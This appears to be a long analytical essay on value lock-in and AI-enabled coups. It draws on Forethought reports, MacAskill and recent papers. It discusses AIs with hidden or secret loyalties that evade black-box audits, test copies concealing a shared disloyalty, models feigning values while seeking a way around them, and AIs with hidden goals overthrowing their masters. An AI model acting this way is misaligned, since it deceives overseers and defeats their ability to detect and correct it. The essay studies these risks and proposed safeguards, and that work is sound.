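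The same arithmetic seems to work for judgements. If each copy of an AI reaches the wrong verdict 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two copies err. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. For a majority of five it is about 0.001%. The report suggests using such votes to remove random changes in values. AIs cannot vote on every possible plan, but a few could propose plans and a majority could approve or reject them.

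### Mistakes that every copy makes

The calculation depends on the word "independently". A stray particle that flips a bit in one computer has no effect on another computer a thousand miles away. But copies of an AI reason in the same way, so an argument that fools one will probably fool the rest. Suppose that half of each copy's errors come from a flaw they all share:

| Copies voting | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if half are shared |
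|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

Adding a million more copies would not bring the last figure below 0.5%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge in a footnote that redundancy removes only uncorrelated errors.

AIs from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, so an institution that uses several of them may not avoid shared flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions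 had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested voting directly with fifteen models, which averaged about 75% correct on 305 multiple-choice questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 84% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The weaker models help explain why the vote did worse than the best model, but not why it fell so far short of 98%.

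None of these experiments tested whether AIs stay faithful to a set of values. A regime could also train its AIs to reason differently from one another, but it would still have to find out which flaws they shared, and it could not learn this by asking them.

Wei Dai, another participant in the forum discussion, described how such a flaw could undo a lock-in. In the example, a civilization has permanently committed itself to maximizing happiness. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilization's AIs share a weakness that leads them to accept it, so every reviewer approves it. The civilization then fills its territory with something it never meant to create.

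Finnveden broadly agreed that this could happen to a civilization that kept thinking about its values. He suggested it could redo its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review it. A civilization that cared only about avoiding change could be "unreasonably conservative" and not let its AIs do anything resembling philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea.

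If all the AIs misread the founders' creed in the same way, they would enforce the misreading just as strictly. The original values would be lost, but the world might still be confined to equally narrow ones, so the mistake might bring no relief to people living under a repressive regime.

### Enforcement without human staff

A ruler who never aged would still depend on officials who might disobey. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

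The proposed solution is to give AIs that share the institution's goal all essential work, including commanding the army, gathering intelligence and producing energy. Strikes would then be harmless, and a plotter would have no discontented officers to recruit. People could threaten the institution only by actively attacking it.

The AIs might change as they learned from their work. For routine jobs, the institution could keep resetting them, much as Shulman's superorganisms replace their members. An AI that designs weapons could not be reset as often, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. The institution would also put copies of its AIs through simulated emergencies to see whether any betrayed it. The paper notes that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if anyone used them on human minds, and that AIs may also have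 interests that matter morally.

At the extreme, a regime could assign a separate AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with about as much computing power as a human brain rented for $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. The authors expect computing to become much cheaper, citing past price drops by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Two decades at the slow end would reduce the annual cost to about $20 trillion, and one decade at the fast end would reduce it to a little over $2 trillion.

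Most of this surveillance would probably be unnecessary. The institution mainly needs to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into space to found a rival. If its AIs are loyal, it has little reason to care what its subjects believe. A government founded on religious conviction would care anyway, but it might not need to watch people either. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill the world with citizens who sincerely approved of him.

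### Threats from outside

A world government would have no foreign armies to fear, so it would mainly have to survive natural disasters. These could not easily destroy it if it kept copies of its AIs and equipment all over the Earth. The worst disasters threaten civilization mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and AIs could survive that by using energy sources other than sunlight. In a few billion years the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, so the government would have to move elsewhere before then.

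Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name alien civilizations as the main exception, though they think contact is probably billions of years away. Apart from aliens, they are most uncertain about computer security. A single attack might spread through a centralized world and cause damage that a divided world would have contained.

The authors consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but they are less certain that AIs would stay faithful to their goals. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are most confident that one could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely.

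### Old values and new questions

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 paper, describes how lock-in could happen without a tyrant. In its scenario, people build the values of 2026 into AIs that allocate resources, and by 2050 those AIs work against what people have come to want. Human institutions have meanwhile lost the skills needed to take back control. The scenario describes well the harm lock-in could do, but it does not show that lock-in would fail, because a regime's founders would want their AIs to ignore later changes in morality.

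They would have more trouble with questions that their own values do not settle. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that value systems are too complex and too implicit to express as a mathematical function. This is a serious problem for a regime that tries to write its creed as a formula, but less serious for one that stores a mind, since the same paper holds that language models have learned people's implicit values from text.

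But a stored mind might answer a question even if there is no fact about what the founders would have said. If 60 of its copies favour one reading of the creed and 40 favour the other, the majority's ruling may not be faithful to the founders. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that the institution could choose an option that was safe, if not ideal, and then train simple AIs to recognize the question and keep it from coming up again. It could even forbid philosophy, or stop technological progress so that fewer new questions arose. But if it stopped progress too early, it might never be able to leave the Earth.

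Wei Dai doubted that a civilization could ban philosophy and keep inventing things, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely. He also thought that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much value would be lost. If the only workable kind destroys 99% of the universe's potential value, people ought to know that before they try it.

A democracy would probably find that drawback unacceptable, but a regime that already wanted to forbid most of what people could do would barely notice it. This gives narrow creeds an advantage. The less a government wants to learn, the easier it is to hold its values fixed, so the methods in the report would suit Bostrom's repressive regime better than a society that wanted to preserve free inquiry. The report acknowledges that these methods could not preserve some values at all, because those values include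 an objection to being locked in.

### AIs that do not share the regime's goals

All of this requires AIs that have the goals their makers intended. The Forethought report concedes that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, but argues that AI could eventually be more reliable than people. Designers could leave out the desires for status, sex and survival that distract human officials, test an AI in thousands of simulated situations, and perhaps read its thoughts.

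*Against Coercion* (2026) predicts the opposite. It argues that an AI capable of responding to reasons will treat values as external constraints if its makers impose them under threat of retraining. Such an AI would claim to hold the values deeply while looking for a way around them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* disagrees, arguing that AI lacks a living thing's drive to maintain itself and takes its goals from its users. Both papers reason from general principles about what an AI must be like, but the answer probably depends on how a particular AI is trained.

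Testing might reveal a disloyal AI. According to the report, the testers would usually be as capable as the AI they were testing, so they could spot any clue that would let it recognize the test. But if the testers were copies of that AI with the same hidden goal, they might conceal its disloyalty. A regime that planned to last a million years would have to rule this out before it gave AI control of its army.

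Michael Plant, another commenter, saw a tension between warnings about lock-in, which assume that people can control AI, and warnings that they will fail to control it. Finnveden answered that the control problem could be solvable in principle even if nobody solves it in time. Failure to solve it would not necessarily help the regime's subjects, since AIs with goals that nobody chose might rule everyone.

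### Evolution and drift

Evolution might erode a tyrant's values too, as Bostrom feared it would erode humanity's. New technologies have repeatedly changed what people believe. Agriculture probably made societies more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Isolation protects a society from such changes only for a while. Japan almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the Japanese government saw a reason to rearm.

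Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that these changes happened because rival groups were matched closely enough that a new technology or set of values could decide which one prevailed. Once one institution dominates the world and can make any number of loyal AIs, an invention is unlikely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow that institution. AIs could also be equally good at fighting and trading whatever their ultimate goals were, in which case selection would do little to favor AIs that served a kind creed over those that served a cruel one.

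This is a good answer for an institution that controls everything within reach, although a benevolent one could still run into trouble. In the paper's example, a benevolent institution wants to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology leads the people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of those aims, a conflict that a tyranny doesn't face.

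The answer is weaker if rivals survive. Competitors that did not preserve their values might grow faster, which was Trammell's worry about backups. Finnveden suggested that competition could instead favour whoever prevented errors best, because random errors might split a civilization into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. Distance is also a problem, because far-off colonies could not quickly consult a central interpreter of the creed, and their readings of it might gradually diverge.

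### How much of the future one actor could settle

MacAskill thinks the main causes of historical change, such as death, rebellion, competition and new technology, could all stop within decades of AGI. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Many people instead expect the effects of present actions to fade over very long periods, since almost nothing in history has stayed fixed.

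A regime would not need perfect control at the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for 20 more, then for 40, and so on. A constant risk of falling in each period, like the risk at each succession, would eventually end the regime. But if, to use invented numbers, the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The risk might not keep falling, but improving AIs would give the regime a plausible way to reduce it.

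A regime might not have to rule the world to lock in its values. *What is lock-in* quotes Riedel's 2021 definition, in which values are locked in when an AI singleton holds them and they never change. But MacAskill thinks several powers could achieve the same result together. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building it into all their military and police AIs, provided each could check the other's. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

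*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that AI could let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliation would also hurt the country itself. They discuss attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but a repressive state might extend such a threat to any attempt to liberate its people. It could then survive for a very long time without being the strongest power.

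MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance here means how widely the possible futures differ in value. His figure would follow, for example, if there were a one-in-three chance that events this century completely determine the future's value, and the variance otherwise stayed the same. He gives the estimate as his own view, without deriving it, so it shows how seriously he takes lock-in but is not independent evidence that lock-in will happen.

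## A small group seizes power with advanced AI

Bostrom suggested in 2002 that the owners of the first superintelligence might impose their values on the world. He did not explain how they would get past the army, the courts or their own staff, presumably because a superintelligence that emerged suddenly enough could overcome all of them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest treatment of the subject and fills in many of the steps missing from the early scenarios. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Their scenarios require AI that surpasses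 top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. The AI's owners would only need to win a struggle for power inside one country, rather than defeat the whole world at once, and could then use that country to extend their power beyond it.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. In a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained how this dependence shapes ordinary coups, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed.

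Soldiers rarely want to fight their own colleagues, so most want to be on the winning side. Before a coup, each expects the others to defend the government and so defends it too, even if most dislike it. The plotters have to reverse this expectation. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it starts to look true. Some plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

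A tenth of an army can defeat the rest because the other nine tenths, though they may oppose the coup, cannot safely find out that they agree with each other. In mature democracies, the same logic protects the government, because soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them happened in robust democracies.

Elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power are a more common danger there. They gradually fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists, a process political scientists call an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Such leaders need many helpers, whom they must offer an ideology or at least an excuse.

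Leaders of a successful coup still need the rest of society's cooperation to run the country. Davidson said that officers who had taken power in Ghana handed it back after discontent spread through the wider population.

### AI workers who obey one person

A ruler with enough capable AI could do without this cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the first of their three risk factors singular loyalty, meaning that AI workers in an army, government or company openly obey one leader. Shulman imagined a ruler getting such obedience from copies of a devoted upload, but an AI developer could try to train AI systems to obey the leader directly.

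A small group could seize power without anyone having planned a coup. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state is the commander-in-chief, so he asks for robots that obey him, and the army is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but never decide which takes priority. He can then give an illegal order that some robots will carry out. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions.

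Civilian officials also limit a leader's power. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. A leader with cheap AI officials could investigate every opponent's taxes and enforce minor regulations only against hostile newspapers. Human officials sometimes delay such orders, leak them or resign, but AI officials might carry them out.

The new ruler could later replace his allies. People who help a dictator usually expect a share of power, and can remove him if he doesn't give it to them. If he can run the army and the economy without them, they can no longer do this. Would-be accomplices therefore have a selfish reason to refuse to help him, provided they realize this in time.

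### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI could also secretly serve one person while appearing to work for the public or its official owner. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leader of an AI company is in the best position to arrange this, especially once AIs have replaced most of the company's engineers. The leader would need no human accomplices, because AIs that obeyed the leader could build the next generation to be secretly loyal too, and later generations could pass the loyalty on until the company's technology reached the armed forces.

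The danger depends on how hard such a loyalty is to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built test models with hidden loyalties and found that auditors without inside access rarely detected them, while checks of the training data reliably did. This suggests that auditors who can only question a finished model may give false reassurance, though the experiment does not show that any company has given a model a hidden loyalty.

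The last risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is much better at strategy or hacking than anything their opponents have. This could happen because training becomes too expensive for competitors, because a government merges the leading projects, or because AI that does AI research puts one company far ahead. An executive might then restrict the company's best model to a handful of people and justify this as a security measure.

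Exclusive access makes the other dangers worse. A president could ask a superhuman adviser how to get loyal AIs into the army without alarming the legislature. An executive with the best AI researchers could make AIs loyal to him in ways too subtle for anybody else to detect. Secretly loyal AIs could in turn give their master exclusive access, by doing their best work only for him and giving his opponents bad advice.

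The plotter might also be mistaken about whom the AI serves. If the AI has hidden goals, it might help with the coup and later overthrow the plotter. The report's argument therefore requires only that a coup leader believes the problem of controlling AI has been solved, whether or not it has.

### Paths to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI, and proposes a rule against each:

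| Path | What the plotter needs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders | Military AIs that put one person's orders above the law | Divide control among several people |
| Using a hidden loyalty | Military AIs that secretly serve someone outside the chain of command | Use several independent AI developers |
| Hacking | Far better cyber capabilities than the defenders have | Use those capabilities to secure critical systems first |
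| Building a secret force | AI that can design and make weapons with few human workers | Require government oversight of weapons development |

Unlike the first three paths, the fourth does not require an army that has already automated many of its weapons. In the report's example, a company grows rich from AI, replaces its staff and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make small armed drones. This path seems the least convincing. Having no human workers would make leaks less likely, but factories on that scale use a lot of land and electricity, and a government worried enough to try to break up the company would presumably be watching them.

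Plotters could also use AI to help with an ordinary coup. Suppose most officers ask the same AI system for strategic advice. Someone who controlled the system could have it tell them all at once that their colleagues support the coup. This would serve the same purpose as capturing a radio station to announce the coup, except that each officer would hear the news privately from a source he trusted.

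The rule about using several developers works only if the AIs from the loyal developers would actively defend the government. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might succeed if 10% of the military AIs were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. If five developers each supply a fifth of an army's AIs, one disloyal developer controls 20%, twice that share. But AIs allowed to use force whenever they judge that a coup is under way could be dangerous too, since they might be mistaken or deceived.

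Dividing command looks more promising. One of the report's proposals would give ordinary officers control of a small group of weapons each, so a general who wanted to use them all would still have to persuade many people. Another would keep AI weapons from firing on citizens at home and leave any human rebellion to human soldiers. Both preserve some of the dependence on people that automation would otherwise remove. They would also make an army slower, so commanders would be tempted to abandon these limits in a war.

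### How many AI workers one company could run

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that a leading company could run millions or billions of AIs by 2030, if AI is by then as efficient as the human brain. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to match a brain, so they allow for anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Their figures imply that the company has about 10^23 operations per second in total:

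- 10^23 / 10^17 = 10^6, or a million copies
- 10^23 / 10^13 = 10^10, or ten billion copies

An AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800, so each copy does the work of almost five people. Together, the copies equal 5 million to 50 billion human workers. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

The report concludes that such a company could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. At the upper end of the range this is plainly true. At the lower end, the company has only a quarter as many workers as the world has researchers, so the conclusion holds only if they are much more skilled than people or most of them work on weapons. The report points out that AIs could think 10 or 100 times faster than people, but with a fixed amount of computing, a company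 that runs its copies 100 times faster can run only a hundredth as many.

The assumed computing power is large but not absurd. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that AI models use, so the company would need the equivalent of 100 million of them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the world had about 12 million in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take two quarters to install. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of that total, or about a million each. A company would therefore have to increase its computing power a hundredfold in five years, or 2.5-fold every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's yearly spending on computing rose about ninetyfold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

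The coup report counts digital workers by comparing computers with brains, which may give numbers that are too low for the tasks AI can do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) concludes that OpenAI could already run tens of millions, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI notes that dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain would have given about 100,000, some 500 times fewer.

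A newer report, from October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the memory in all AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. A company with a tenth of that memory could run 3 to 17 million, which is already within the range Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar gave for 2030.

But many of these agents could not yet replace a person. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. If a later model does, the number of copies could grow quickly, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year.

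The difference between a million workers and ten billion probably matters little for a coup in one country. The American federal government employs between two and three million civilians, so even a million workers could do much of its work. Physical work is a tighter limit, because robot soldiers have to be built in factories, while software can copy itself in minutes. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but engineers have yet to build robots that can do everything a soldier does.

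### From one country to the world

A coup is not an existential catastrophe if it affects only one country and other countries can help undo it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a coup could affect the whole world, because very rapid AI progress might let the leading country dominate all the others. The United States leads now, and China might one day. Whoever seized power in the leading country could also take control of its lead in AI, and could then use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

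A group that seized one country would still be far from ruling the world. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Several countries have nuclear weapons, which have so far protected even North Korea. A coup might also weaken the country if scientists fled or allies stopped selling it chip-making equipment. The new rulers would need a lead large enough to overcome these obstacles, and would have to use it before anyone caught up.

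Some people think the risk is high anyway. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings.

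That is more than 70 times the 0.3% that 80,000 Hours gave for a lasting totalitarian regime, but the two numbers measure different things. Somebody who saw a 50% chance that both of nonplus's assumptions are true would assign about 11.5% to this source. The 25 rulers might also be tolerant, in which case the result need not be a shriek. Even so, most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how much power AI would give to whoever controls it.

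Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

If this is right, a coup is sometimes unnecessary. The rulers of an autocracy already control their state, so they would only need to win the competition abroad. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar designed their safeguards for democracies, and many of those safeguards would not constrain an autocrat who wants his army to obey only him.

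### Rivals, soldiers and governments

A coup by one AI company looks unlikely as long as others have almost equally good AI. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other. If one of them attempted a coup, the others could warn the government and help it find hidden loyalties or defend its computers.

Cotra still considers the situation precarious, particularly if AI research by AIs leads to an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months could then become a very large difference in ability, as it did for the two uploads three months apart. She also expects every army to depend on AI for protection from other AI armies, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. A government could not then safely switch off its supplier's products, even if it had begun to distrust the supplier.

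Competition between closely matched AI companies gives less protection against a head of state, who may be able to buy from all of them or order them all to cooperate. In that case, the companies' ability to refuse matters more than how evenly matched they are.

Another obstacle is gaining control of physical force. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that this is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AIs that overthrow governments, but his doubts also apply fairly well to a company without an army. They apply less to a president or a general, who already lawfully commands an army and only needs to keep it obedient.

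Courts and legislatures can resist a president too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reasonably argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. One answer is that these institutions may be too slow. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that checks and balances had evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and might not work against somebody with a huge, fast AI workforce. A court may take months to rule on an illegal order, and AI officials could carry out thousands more in that time. But judges and legislators could use AI as well, so this answer is persuasive only if the executive has much better AI than they do. That is one reason the coup report recommends giving legislators from every party access to the same systems.

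People might also lose power gradually, without a coup. Hadshar described such a country to 80,000 Hours. It still holds elections, and its voters are getting rich and choose whoever offers them the most. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide its foreign policy and investments and shape what people believe. Soldiers and judges would never face a single moment when they clearly had to choose a side.

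Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and argue that even the oligarchs might lose control. They think states and economies have served people mainly because they needed people's participation. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content, and leaders who tried to keep humans involved would lose out to competitors. This loss of control could be as permanent as a dictatorship, though nobody would have chosen it. Their argument does not show that a small group will rule, but it suggests people would be less able to resist one, because they could no longer threaten to stop working or paying taxes.

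### Models that refuse to help

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI models to refuse to take part in coups, as many soldiers would. Developers already write documents that describe how a model should behave and then train it to follow them. The researchers recommend that these documents require AIs to obey the law and forbid them to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty or get around a developer's security.

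Some developers have since adopted rules of this kind. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. The company compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, and hopes that such refusals can replace the check that human helpers used to provide. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. In 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise ruled out using its models to erode participation in civic life.

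These rules should make it harder for an official or a junior executive to misuse an ordinary model, but they do much less to stop the people who control the training. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and a company's leaders could train a different model without the rules. The coup report therefore recommends that several people approve any access to such a model.

Refusal is also a limited defence. Under the constitution, if somebody steals Claude or bypasses Anthropic's official procedures, Claude should stop helping and otherwise stay passive. This denies the plotter a workforce, but in Davidson's example the disloyal 10% can succeed as long as the other AIs stay passive. Anthropic has a good reason for the rule, since a model with mistaken judgement might otherwise fight the people trying to correct it. But the rule means that people, or some other system, would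 have to resist the plotter.

A model may not recognize a coup, because much of the work would resemble lobbying, legal research or routine security testing, and a careful plotter could divide it into innocent-looking pieces. The report recommends that companies keep records, and that reviewers who know each user's job look for patterns across many sessions. A rule to obey the law is not enough by itself, because an executive coup can proceed through laws that a friendly legislature has passed, and giving an AI a hidden loyalty may not be a crime.

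Someone also has to decide what the rules mean in a disputed case. If AIs follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain enormous power. If AIs defer to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If AIs rely on their own reading of the text, a clever plotter may find a loophole. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not settle who should decide, but they recommend testing both the rules and the models on a huge number of strange cases beforehand, which could expose bad rules.

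### Audits and their access

Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties before an army or a government buys an AI. The coup report recommends that companies let these auditors examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced the model. The results of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* support giving auditors access to at least the training data.

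In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. They should make it harder for a company to misrepresent its safety work, but whether they would catch a hidden loyalty depends on how much the auditors are allowed to see and whether they look for one. The audits may also come too late, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want safeguards in place before AI can give real help with a coup.

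A company can drop its internal checks at short notice. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article from the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous. This had nothing to do with a coup, and another team may do the same work. But a leader who wanted to avoid scrutiny could reorganize a company in the same way. A legal duty to admit auditors would be harder to escape.

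Whistleblowers are an alternative to auditors, and the report recommends stronger protection for them. They will become less useful as AIs replace employees, because fewer people will be there to notice wrongdoing. The report also suggests training AIs to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Companies may hesitate to do this, because false alarms would expose their secrets and could ruin innocent people.

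### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Developers have good reasons not to release some models. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding security flaws for a general release, and first gave it to selected organizations that maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had similarly recommended giving defenders powerful cyber capabilities before anyone else. Giving defenders access first makes a coup by hacking harder, but it also leaves a private company to decide who deserves protection.

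The debate has since moved to whether companies should release their strongest models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer thought these models could be released safely, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

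An internal-only policy would keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and ordinary criminals, but it would not protect anyone from the company's own leaders, and it would increase their advantage over everyone else. Outsiders might not know what the models could do, so they could not prepare. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our political and social systems are mature enough to wield the power AI will bring. The same doubt applies to a few companies wielding that power alone.

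A developer can withhold a model from the public without restricting it to a few executives. For capabilities that are too dangerous to release publicly, the Forethought report proposes giving access to auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of the executive and legislative branches, with several of these groups monitoring how everyone uses them. For strategic advice, it would include company boards, many employees and politicians from all parties. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the right number depends on the capability. A model that can design a virus should have far fewer users than one that is unusually good at planning election campaigns.

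For similar reasons, the researchers are wary of merging a country's AI companies into one national project. A merger could reduce dangerous competition and make it easier to guard against foreign spies. But nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its work, and the army would depend on a single supplier. The researchers would accept a merger only if it were necessary to reduce other risks, and only with oversight by legislators and courts, and preferably by allied countries.

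### Who may limit military use

Contracts are another safeguard in the report. A company can sell AI to a government on terms that forbid certain uses, and the government cannot change those terms alone. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this idea.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked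 the full court to rehear the case.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It shows that a government that cannot rewrite a contract can still punish a company for insisting on it. Other suppliers will notice, and the next one may ask for less. Anthropic's terms would have covered only Claude, so even if the company had won them, the Pentagon could have bought unrestricted AI elsewhere.

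The government's argument also has some merit. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear this kind of influence in the form of military AIs that secretly serve their developer. Whichever side wins the lawsuit, an army that gives its supplier a veto will have to trust the supplier, and one that removes every limit will have to trust whoever commands it.

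Limits that a legislature writes and courts enforce would not depend on the goodwill of a company or a president. They would bind every supplier equally, so no company would lose business by insisting on them. They would fail if the president's party controlled the legislature and did whatever he wanted, but a company's terms of service would probably not hold for long then either.

### Safeguards as a pretext

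A leader could use fear of a coup to prepare his own. He might say that an AI company is plotting against the state, put his allies in charge of supervising it, and so gain the control he had accused its executives of seeking. A company's founder could likewise justify secrecy by saying that the government is plotting to seize power. Leaders who fear that a foreign rival will use AI to dominate the world may also speed up their own programmes and remove safeguards that slow the work down.

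Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because many people who would take power if it were easy will not go looking for an opportunity. They also hope that leaders will agree on strict rules now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This second argument is already weaker than it was in 2025, because the leading companies and governments are easy to name and their leaders can guess that strict rules would bind them more than anyone else.

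The risk of a pretext is a reason to look closely at who would operate each safeguard. A supervisor whom the president alone can appoint and dismiss adds to the president's power, even if the supervisor's official job is to prevent coups. An audit office with members from several parties, or a rule that both a court and a military commander must approve an order, is harder for one faction to capture. Such safeguards are also slower and more likely to deadlock, so their supporters will have to defend them hardest during an emergency, when a leader has the best excuse for removing them.
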